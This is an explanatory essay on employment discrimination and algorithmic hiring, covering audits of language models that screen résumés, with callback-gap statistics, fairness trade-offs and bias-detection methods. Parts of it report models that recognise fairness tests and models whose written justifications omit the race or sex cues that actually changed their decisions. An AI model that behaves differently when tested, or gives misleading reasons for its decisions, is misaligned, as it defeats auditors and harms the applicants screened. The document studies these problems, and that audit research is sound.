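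*A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) named the companies for the first time and graded 97 of them. The grading method first pulls each company's measured gap towards the average of all the companies, as Phelps's employer does with applicants' test scores. One version uses the average for the company's industry instead. The method then compares the companies in pairs and calculates the probability that one really discriminates more than the other. It weighs the value of ranking them against the risk of getting the order wrong. Companies tend to share a grade when the evidence is weak, so there are only a few grades. Several of the companies with the largest racial gaps sold cars or car parts.

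A bad grade is based on a company's first replies to applicants for entry-level jobs between 2019 and 2021. It doesn't show who got the jobs, or whether the gap in replies came from all the company's branches or only a few.

A callback gap also doesn't reveal why employers discriminate, and whether profit and fairness conflict depends on the reason. Researchers can sometimes infer the reason indirectly. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment where 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, following the same script. The final offers to black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men, and the researchers concluded that the discrimination came mainly from the dealers themselves rather than the owners or other customers. Among the large employers, Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at the more profitable companies. Becker's theory would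 predict this if much of the discrimination came from prejudice that reduces profits, although a correlation among about a hundred companies could have other explanations.

### The same manager and the same case

Kleinberg and colleagues write that it is "impossible with humans" to examine how a decision-maker was built or to experiment with its behaviour. The claim about experiments is too strong, because Mullainathan, one of the four co-authors, had already run the most famous one. A few pages later they describe that experiment and make the narrower and better point that its evidence is statistical and cannot establish what happened in any individual decision.

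If an employer ignores names and calls back a quarter of all applicants more or less at random, a white and a black applicant sent by a researcher will get different answers 37.5 percent of the time. In half of those cases, the white applicant will get the call. A single pair is therefore very weak evidence of discrimination. The comparison is also imperfect, because the applications must be worded differently to keep the employer from noticing the test, and whoever reads the second has already read the first.

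A researcher could measure a cooperative manager's average preference by asking the manager to rate a hundred invented résumés with names assigned at random. But the manager would know that someone was watching, and the result would not explain why the manager rejected a particular woman the year before. The manager can't forget her and judge her application again as if she were a man, in the same mood and against the same competing applicants.

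Researchers now send language models the same kind of paired résumés, and if the program has been stored, they can also rerun the application it rejected. The rejected applicant in the real estate lawsuit can't do this with a human manager. If the firm were large enough, a paired test might show that it calls back men more often than equally qualified women, but she still wouldn't know whether it would have hired her if she had been a man.

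## What a firm must state when it builds a screening system

A firm that trains a screening system has to define a good worker, whereas a manager can reject an applicant without doing so. The firm must choose an outcome for the system to predict, a set of past cases to train it on, and the facts it will use about each applicant. Someone also has to set the score an applicant needs to pass. All four choices leave a record if the firm keeps its files, and any of them can put one group at a disadvantage.

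### The objective

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force hiring officers. Some past officers made many arrests, while others were good at building rapport with residents. If the force trains its program to predict arrests, the force will gradually fill with officers who are good at making arrests.

Even when a job has an obvious measure of output, a firm can choose to measure something else. A data-entry firm could count how much data each worker enters, or hours at the desk, on the grounds that an unused computer is wasted money. If women have more to do at home, counting hours will favour men. A manager who wanted to keep women out could choose hours for that reason without mentioning sex.

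A manager would have some trouble defending the choice of what a screening system predicts if the firm's own records contradicted the stated reason. Suppose a firm claims that it predicts punctual attendance because it values attendance above everything else. If attendance hardly features in its years of performance reviews and promotions, the claim looks false. Kleinberg and colleagues think evidence of this kind will be much easier to obtain than a confession.

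### The training data

A program can learn about job performance only from people the firm has hired. A manager who feels threatened by very competent women might hire women only if they interviewed badly. If the firm's data doesn't include the interviews, and people who interview badly tend to work less well, the women in the data will do worse than men with the same qualifications, and the program will underrate women who apply later. A workplace hostile to women can have a similar effect by lowering their performance. If a firm has hired very few women, the program's predictions about them will be rough.

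A malicious firm could even hire the least productive minority applicants for a while to give the whole group a bad record. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the training data with the firm's full pool of past applicants and with data from elsewhere. This might catch crude manipulation, but it would be less useful against the threatened manager, because no file contains what the manager noticed in the interviews.

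### The inputs

An employer might look up the rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not those of two-year colleges. Or it might record which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there, which penalises good students from bad schools. In both cases, collecting more information would help the disadvantaged group.

Leaving out race can also create a disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues used American survey data on 4,274 white and 469 black students to predict college grades from high school records, then simulated admitting half of the students. They compared admitted classes in which 14 percent of students would get low grades. The class was 7 percent black when the model ignored race and 19 percent black when it used race. High school records predicted college grades differently for black and white students, so a model that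 applied one formula to everyone misranked many black applicants.

The sample of black students is small, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Kleinberg and colleagues expect courts to be very uncomfortable with any program that uses race, though they think this discomfort may be a mistake.

### The cutoff

The same scores can produce very different selection ratios depending on where the firm sets the cutoff. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. With a cutoff one standard deviation below the higher average, 84 percent of the higher-scoring group and 69 percent of the other pass, a ratio of 0.82. Moving the cutoff to one standard deviation above the higher average lowers the pass rates to 16 and 7 percent, and the ratio to 0.42.

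A firm therefore satisfies the four-fifths rule if it uses the program to weed out the weakest applicants, but fails it badly if it uses the program to pick the very best. The cutoff may depend only on how many interviews the firm can afford.

### Tracing a gap to its source

Kleinberg and colleagues show how to calculate how much of a gap in average scores comes from the firm's choices and how much from differences that arose before anyone applied. They start with the gap in true productivity and add what each choice contributes. The invented figures below show how far men's average annual sales exceed women's at each stage.

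| Stage | Men's lead | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| True productivity | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The outcome the firm chose to measure | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| The best prediction of that outcome from the firm's inputs | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| The trained program's scores | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Half of the final gap comes from the choice of outcome. The last row covers both the training data and the training procedure. Kleinberg and colleagues call the $2,000 in the first row structural disadvantage, which might come from worse schools. The firm didn't cause this disadvantage, but the law may still require the firm to justify a hiring rule that passes it on.

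The amounts always add up, because each one is the difference between two neighbouring stages. Nobody has a record of true productivity, though. If the firm had one, it would presumably have used it as the objective. An examiner can measure how the gap changes when one recorded outcome replaces another, but people can still disagree about how much of the rest of the gap existed before the application. The method also deals only with average scores, so it leaves out the cutoff.

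Training is easier to check. An outsider with the same data, inputs and outcome can train a second program, and if it predicts much better than the firm's, the firm was either careless or hiding something. The outsider can also run the firm's training procedure on simulated data in which black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting program still strongly prefers white applicants, something is wrong with the procedure.

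### First-year sales or two-year sales

In the real estate lawsuit, the rejected woman's experts rerun the applications and find that the program treats men and women alike. They then examine what it was built to predict. A program that predicts first-year sales selects fewer women, but one that predicts sales over the first two years does not, and switching would have little effect on the firm's total sales. The firm would find it hard to defend choosing first-year sales.

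Perhaps first-year sales depend heavily on whom an agent already knows, and men start with more contacts. Nobody at the firm need have meant any harm, since a manager may have picked the first year because the figures arrive sooner. The two-year target also has difficulties, because the firm can't learn from its most recent hires and has to decide how to count an agent who quit after fourteen months.

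In this version, the plaintiff has found a practice that hurt women, but the firm loses very little by ending it. The practice therefore reflects a careless choice more than a conflict between profit and fairness.

### What six swaps cost

Because the program scores everyone, a firm can estimate what it would lose by hiring a different set of people. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the program can produce a series of rankings, each with its own effect on minority hiring and on sales.

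Suppose 700 people from group A and 300 from group B apply for 100 sales jobs. The firm hires the 100 with the highest predicted sales, 80 from A and 20 from B. The selection rates are 11.4 percent for A and 6.7 percent for B, a ratio of 0.58. The firm could raise the ratio by replacing its lowest-scoring hires from A with the highest-scoring rejected applicants from B. Five swaps would raise it to 0.78, and a sixth would raise it to 0.82, with 74 hires from A and 26 from B.

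The cost depends on how close the scores are near the cutoff. The 100 hires should bring in about $20 million in sales. If each of the six swaps loses an average of $3,000 in predicted sales, the total loss is $18,000, less than a tenth of one percent of sales, which is hardly a conflict. An average loss of $60,000 per swap would total $360,000, or 1.8 percent of sales, which is a conflict.

The firm couldn't legally make the swaps directly, because that would be disparate treatment. Since 1991 the Civil Rights Act has also expressly forbidden employers to use different cutoffs for different groups on employment tests. The calculation only estimates what the firm would give up to follow the norm. To act on that estimate, the firm would need another objective or other inputs that produce a similar list, as the two-year target does in the lawsuit.

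### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

In the six swaps, fairness means a selection ratio of at least 0.8. People have proposed many other measures, and a program usually can't satisfy them all if the groups have different base rates (shares of applicants who would do the job well).

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 of those from A and 20 of those from B would do the job well. The program makes some mistakes:

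| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 50 | 20 |
| Share of those who pass who are suitable | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of suitable applicants who pass | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants who pass | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Applicants who pass are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and suitable applicants have the same chance of passing. But an unsuitable applicant from A is four times as likely to pass as one from B. The firm could remove this difference by passing 16 unsuitable people from B instead of 4. Only half of the 32 people who passed from B would then be suitable, compared with 80% of those from A.

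A better program could make the differences smaller, but it couldn't remove all of them unless it made no mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, working with the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, proved this for risk scores in 2016. At about the same time, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result for decisions with only two outcomes, such as pass and fail. Her result follows from an equation:

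share of unsuitable who pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of suitable who pass

Here p is the base rate and v is the share of passing applicants who are suitable. The result is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If v and the share of suitable applicants who pass are the same in both groups but p differs, the left side of the equation must differ too. Even a perfect program, which would satisfy all three measures, would pass 50 people from A and 20 from B, a selection ratio of 0.4.

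This conflict is partly within society. Employers mostly want the people who pass to be suitable, suitable applicants want a good chance of passing, and regulators may look at the selection ratio. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that choosing between notions of fairness is a political act, not a purely technical one, even though system designers often make the choice.

### A design that improved both

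An apparent conflict between a firm and society sometimes comes from how the firm built its screening program. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

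The researchers trained two programs on applications from 2016 and 2017 and simulated which later applicants each would have chosen to interview. Both programs predicted whether an interview would lead to a hire. The standard program simply chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring program added a bonus for applicants it knew less about:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

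Suppose an applicant with a familiar background has a predicted chance of 10 percent, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and one with an unusual background has a predicted chance of 8 percent, with an uncertainty of 3 points. With a bonus of about twice the uncertainty, their scores are about 12 and 14, so the second applicant gets the interview. The result then goes into the training data, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

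| | Recruiters | Standard program | Exploring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring program hired more efficiently than the recruiters and selected more black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, though nobody had given it a diversity target. Somebody who compared only the recruiters and the standard program would wrongly conclude that the company had to interview fewer of these applicants to hire more efficiently. Like the switch to two-year sales, the exploring program's design reflected a longer-term view of what the firm wanted.

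Nobody used these programs to make real decisions. The researchers estimated how likely rejected applicants were to be hired if interviewed, based on similar applicants who got interviews. These estimates would be too optimistic if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that weren't in the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters noticed few such weaknesses.

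A more serious limitation is that the study measures "quality" mainly by whether the company hired the person, so the measure includes any prejudice among the interviewers. The exploring program also had a somewhat lower hiring rate than the standard one, and the Asian share of interviewees fell from 57 percent under the recruiters to 43 percent. The company could improve on its recruiters in both respects, but some applicants would still be worse off.

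### Aims that nobody had stated

These examples fit Coyle and Weller's suggestion that having to state an objective may expose hidden trade-offs. They note that some of the hardest questions about explaining a program concern the accountability of the organisation that uses it, though people often treat explanation as a technical problem. In the real estate case, the awkward question is why the firm chose first-year sales, and people can ask that without understanding how the program works.

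A firm's goals can conflict, just as a government's can. Its sales director may want strong sellers, its personnel department may want people who stay, and its lawyers may want to avoid lawsuits. They can all agree to hire "the best worker" while meaning different things by it, but if they have to combine their aims in one score, they must decide, for example, how many dollars of sales an extra year of service is worth.

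A firm can give a program an objective without telling anyone what it is. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to award school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. Coyle's article for Brookings explains that the purpose was to prevent grade inflation, but officials had not said so publicly beforehand. The algorithm relied mostly on each school's previous results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. Small classes were exempt, which helped expensive private schools. After several days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' predictions. The conflict between preventing inflation and treating each pupil fairly became public only after thousands of pupils had received their grades.

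### What the record leaves out

The philosopher Rune Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, gives a hiring example in which a stated objective does reveal a good deal. A firm that wants people who work well in a team may find teamwork hard to measure. It could have managers rate CVs for teamwork, but their ratings may be unreliable or biased. Sales figures are more dependable but measure only part of what the firm wants. If the designers explain why they chose sales figures, an outsider can see what they gave up.

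Nyrup objects that knowing what the designers intended is different from knowing what the program will do. One American health program ranked patients' needs by how much had been spent on their care. Less tended to be spent on Black patients than on equally sick patients of other races, so the program underrated their needs. Checking its predictions against the spending data would not have revealed the problem, because the program's designers had used spending as the measure of need. Someone had to compare the results with separate information about how ill the patients were. Similarly, a hiring program that predicts managers' ratings will look accurate to anyone who checks it only against those ratings.

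A program can also meet its objective in a way nobody intended. Nyrup describes a system for classifying skin lesions that learned to detect rulers, because photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include one. In hiring, Li and colleagues mention an audit of a résumé-screening model which found that the two characteristics it favoured most were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. The designers presumably did not intend to favour people named Jared, so asking them about their aims would not have revealed this preference.

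This is a good argument against relying on a statement of objectives alone. It is less damaging to Kleinberg and colleagues, who also want firms to hand over the data and the programs. But even with full access, an examiner has to recognise that something is wrong. A preference for applicants named Jared is obviously absurd, but a program that favoured one plausible kind of good salesperson over another would be much harder to criticise, even if it shut out many women.

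### When the price is misleading

A trade-off can be stated precisely and still not be real. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, objects to the common assumption that a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness must reflect a conflict between the values themselves. A fairness rule excludes some possible models, so it can't raise the accuracy of the best one available and may lower it. But many models may predict almost equally well while treating groups quite differently, in which case the rule reduces accuracy very little.

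The measured cost may also be wrong if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the firm wants. Suppose that in the expensive version of the six swaps, managers had always given the best clients to salespeople from group A. Past sales would then exaggerate that group's ability, and some or all of the $360,000 loss would disappear if the firm divided its clients evenly. The base rates in the fairness example could be misleading for the same reason.

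Fazelpour adds that a program is usually only part of a decision. A less accurate program may lead to better hires if its mistakes differ from the interviewers' mistakes, because each can catch some of the other's. Effects can also change over time. Research on work teams suggests that greater diversity can hurt the performance of very uniform teams but help teams that are already somewhat diverse, so a firm might lose at first and gain later. But if a lender approves loans for disadvantaged people who can't repay them, the defaults damage their credit records and may eventually widen the gap that the lender was trying to close.

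This doesn't remove every conflict, and Fazelpour doesn't claim that it does. Where customers prefer white salespeople, for example, hiring fairly may still cost the firm money. A firm that finds a large cost should first check whether a better outcome measure or better inputs would reduce it. Any cost that remains is much stronger evidence of a real conflict than the first estimate was.

### Asking a language model for good candidates

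A firm that gives résumés to a language model and asks it to pick good candidates makes only some of these choices. It decides what information to include, such as applicants' names, and it may set a cutoff, such as interviewing everyone who scores at least eight out of ten. But it states no objective, so the model may rank a steady sales record above a better degree even though no one at the firm has decided which matters more.

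The plaintiff's experts in the real estate case would then have little to analyze. They couldn't ask what would happen if first-year sales were replaced with two-year sales, because the firm had never specified either. They couldn't put a dollar value on the six swaps, because the difference between a score of seven and a score of eight isn't in dollars. The firm could later compare the scores with actual sales, but only for the people it had hired.

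A more detailed instruction would record more of the firm's choices. If the firm told the model to count sales experience twice as heavily as education, an outsider could ask why. But the model might not weigh them that way, so the firm would have to test it. The firm could instead use the language model only to extract facts from résumés, such as years of experience, and feed these into a program trained to predict sales. It would then have to choose whether to predict first-year or two-year sales.

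## Testing a model by changing the applicant

An examiner can test a language model by changing the applicant and running the model again, even if the firm has given the model no objective. Researchers have tested employers this way for decades, but a model is easier to test because it responds within seconds and doesn't retain the previous résumé.

### Counting the pairs that split

The examiner runs the same application through the model under two names and records both decisions. Most pairs get the same decision. In the rest, only one applicant gets through, and the examiner checks whether applicants from one group get through more often.

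In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

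The result is a callback gap like the one in tests of employers:

callback gap = (share of white-named applicants called back − share of black-named applicants called back) × 100

Pairs with the same decision add equally to both shares, so only the split pairs affect the gap. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, called back only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the black-named applicant in 443:

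(953 − 443) / 24,024 × 100 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 of them would divide into about 698 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the real counts are from an even division:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious. Chance alone would take this figure above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so a result of 186 leaves no real doubt that the model favoured white names. The four pairs for each advertisement aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap on 2,000 random resamples of the advertisements, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

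McNemar's test detects only whether a model favors one version of the applicant over the other when its decisions differ. GPT-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, favored one version in 1,382 pairs and the other in 1,421. That gap is practically zero, yet the model made different decisions within nearly 12 percent of its pairs.

### Fourteen models

The table lists the models from the one that most favoured white names to the one that most favoured black names. A positive gap means the model favoured white or male applicants.

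| Model | Only white-named applicant called back | Only black-named applicant called back | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
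| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5's race gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine of the 13 favoured black names, and the other four, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude 3 Haiku in the table, had race gaps that chance could explain. The gaps for Gemini and Grok are doubtful because they lose significance after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models tested for a sex gap favoured women, and two showed no clear gap.

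The same gap in callback rates lowers the selection ratio more when fewer applicants are called back. GPT-3.5 called back 91 percent of applicants, so its selection ratio for black names was still about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku called back only a quarter. Its callback rates work out to roughly 28 percent for women and 22 percent for men, a ratio of 0.79, which would just fail the four-fifths rule.

Gao and colleagues think the change comes from the training that developers give a model after it has learned from raw text. In their view, this training first replaced a preference for white names with a preference for black ones, then moved the models towards neutrality as developers got better at it. That may be right, but the early part of the explanation rests on a single model. An older study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024),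 also complicates it. The researchers changed the names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Most of the models they tested, including a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. The difference from Gao and colleagues' result may be due to the model version or the job.

Preferring black applicants is disparate treatment, just as preferring white applicants is. But it is hard to see how an employer would profit from either preference when the two résumés are identical, so these gaps look more like errors than conflicts between firm and society.

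### One rejected applicant

If a stored program always gives the same output for the same input, the experts in the real estate lawsuit would need to rerun it only once to learn whether it would have passed the rejected woman if she had been a man. But language models can give different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of zero.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compared the effect of changing applicants' demographic details with the effect of rerunning the model, using two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the details had no significant effect on either model's scores or rankings. It altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as a rerun did, and GPT-6.1 Sol's less than a rerun did. According to the paper, this variation between runs can hide a bias or look like one.

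Because the model's answer can vary between runs, a rejected applicant's experts would have to run each version of her application many times. Suppose it passes in 30 of 100 runs under her own name and in 50 of 100 under a man's. Luck would rarely produce so large a difference, so the experts could say that she would have had a better chance as a man. They still couldn't say that she would have passed the original screening. They should also try several names, since a single pair may differ in more than the sex they suggest.

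In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how four models scored applicants with Indian surnames, some associated with castes and tribes that India's constitution protects. On average, the surnames made no significant difference. But one model gave the same weakened résumé for an IT job 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is associated with a protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Another model gave two applicants for a legal job scores just as far apart, with the higher score going to the one with a protected group's surname. Gaps like these can cancel out in an average, and without rerunning the tests nobody can tell whether the names caused them.

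### Yes, no, or a score

A test that records only yes-or-no decisions can miss differences in how a model scores applicants. Roy and colleagues wrote résumés for 14 jobs, then removed qualifications that the job required or added ones that it preferred. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72. The score fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. When the researchers asked the model for a yes-or-no decision instead, it shortlisted all three versions every time. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change the decision, changing the applicant's name is unlikely to change it either, even if it lowers the score by several points.

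Asking the model to compare applicants creates another problem. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, two of the models chose the weaker one more often than the stronger one.

The choice of statistic can affect a test's result. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a method that applies nine measures to the same set of altered résumés. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance, but two other measures, including one that tracks how far candidates move in the ranking, gave borderline results. One of these results concerned the neutral résumés, which carried no demographic signal.

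### A large test that found nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models to measure how much a test's design affects its result. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk had found that models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. If the same happened in hiring, two honest examiners could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

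The researchers used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and gave every profile 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. In each field and format, the researchers compared black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. This gave 36 planned comparisons, of which about two would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, none was significant, and the reversal that Lukk reported did not appear. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models accepted black-named applicants less often by 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 600.

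A test can also miss a bias because it isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in the medical rankings. They recovered a planted bias of half a place almost exactly, but couldn't reliably detect one of a tenth of a place. For hiring they collected more rankings, and could then rule out a penalty for black applicants of more than about 0.05 places. They couldn't rule out one of that size in lending or medicine. The ratings gave weak evidence of the opposite bias in hiring, where black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the correction.

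These results can be reconciled with those of Gao and colleagues. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured black names by about one percentage point in the larger study. Vohra and Ravikiran asked each model for only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions on black-named applicants, so a one-point gap would amount to about one decision per model. Recent models may well have a small bias that takes tens of thousands of pairs to detect.

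### When the model recognises the test

Some of the groups of four contained the same application under four names, one for each race. The models always ranked all four equally. This could mean that they were fair, or that they detected a test and adjusted their rankings. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. In 89 percent of cases, the answer described it as a test of fairness or bias.

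The researchers also included groups in which the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied the applications in all of these groups too, and called the groups fairness tests just as often. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. They don't show fairness either, since the instruction allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical. Such a test can't show what a model would do with real applicants, who are never identical.

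The researchers therefore disguised the test so that no single request looked like one. They put four applications of different quality in each group and rotated the names between groups, so that every race had equally strong applications over the whole experiment. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open question about the purpose of these requests, only 2 percent of the answers mentioned fairness. When they offered a list of purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose it 70 percent of the time. But the models chose it about as often for disguised groups in which race didn't vary, apparently because the list gave them the idea.

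Position on the list mattered about as much as anything about the applicant. The first of four candidates gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically may be giving people with certain surnames a small, permanent advantage. Being listed first helped here, but being listed later helped in Roy and colleagues' experiment, so employers can't rely on one standard correction. They can instead run the model several times, shuffling the list each time.

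Vohra and Ravikiran also made a mistake, which they report in full. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, black-named applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-named ones, but the schedule had paired black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Even specialists in designing such tests can find it hard to change only the name.

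So one experiment isn't enough to establish whether a model discriminates. As Vohra and Ravikiran write, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." But this only partly weakens the case for testing. When the models received a single application, they never described it as a fairness test unless the question offered that answer. The plaintiff's experts would submit applications one at a time and could use the employer's own instruction. General tests of a model are a poorer guide to what one employer's system does.

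### The employer's own prompt

The instruction can make a large difference. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first tested models with a short, artificial request like those in earlier studies, plus a warning not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. It then kept the warning but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) invited black applicants to interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumés.

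The gap disappeared when the researchers told the models to reason step by step before deciding, but it returned when they added that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get through. The largest differences reached 12 points, and they always favoured black applicants and women. The bias stayed about the same even after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description of itself.

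Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models than these, and newer models may do better. But they used bare instructions that named no company, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in a similar setting. Vohra and Ravikiran's result therefore doesn't show that newer models would be fair with a real employer's prompt.

The employer also writes the job advertisement in the prompt. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small models candidates explicitly labelled by sex or race. Women got weaker recommendations when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and non-white candidates did worse when it asked for "seamless cultural fit". The size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring, because few résumés state the applicant's race and the advertisements in the sex experiment differed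 in job title as well as wording. Still, the effects disadvantaged minority candidates, unlike most recent results from tests that used names.

### Asking for reasons

An examiner can also ask the model why it rejected someone. Unlike a rerun, which shows what the model does when the applicant changes, the explanation is only more text from the same model and may have little to do with what produced the decision.

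Where the models' decisions were biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or sex, first by keyword and then by having another model read it. They found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was selecting black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and picked out the 63 résumés where changing the applicant's race or sex had reversed its decision. In all 63, the model justified its decision on neutral grounds and never mentioned race or sex.

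The shoppers did something similar when they chose stockings by their position and explained the choice by quality. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model can't reach the answer without the intermediate steps. Judging a résumé is different, because a respectable reason is available for almost any decision.

Models differ in how much they disclose. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that affect decisions but go unmentioned in the reasoning, and found effects of 3 to 5 percent across hiring, lending and university admissions. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open and often speculated about an applicant's background in its reasoning, but it still had racial biases in hiring that it didn't mention. An employer who keeps a model's explanations on file has a record of plausible reasons, roughly like those a manager would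 have given. Unlike a manager's reasons, the model's can be checked by rerunning the application with the applicant's details changed.

### What a changed name misses

A name test would miss some of the most important kinds of discrimination. Suppose a firm deletes all names before screening, and its model rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year and passes half of the rest. If 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have such a gap, the model passes 35 percent of women and 45 percent of men. The selection ratio is 0.78, below the warning line. A name test would still find no split pairs, because the names are deleted before the model screens anyone.

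The career gap is a proxy, a fact that stands in for a protected trait because the two often occur together. A postcode can be a proxy for race. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar clues from the teaching applications, the selection ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

Examiners can change the proxies too. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. The models they tested favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. Because a college signals other things besides race, the researchers also altered the models.

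Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for prompts about black people and for prompts about white people, and took the difference as the direction that represents race. While the model was reading a résumé, they moved each list along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

new list = old list − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

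If black applicants average 8 on this scale and white applicants average 2, the researchers set everyone to 5. They did the same for sex. The gap between the colleges mostly disappeared, even though the researchers had found the race direction from prompts that had nothing to do with colleges. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race. But the method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an outsider can use it only if the developer has made those public.

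The wording of a résumé can matter more than the applicant's name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The women's and men's versions had the same work history but different names, titles and pronouns, and a few phrases that fit gender stereotypes, such as an "understanding" people manager for a woman and a "technical" lead for a man. Every model gave the men's versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

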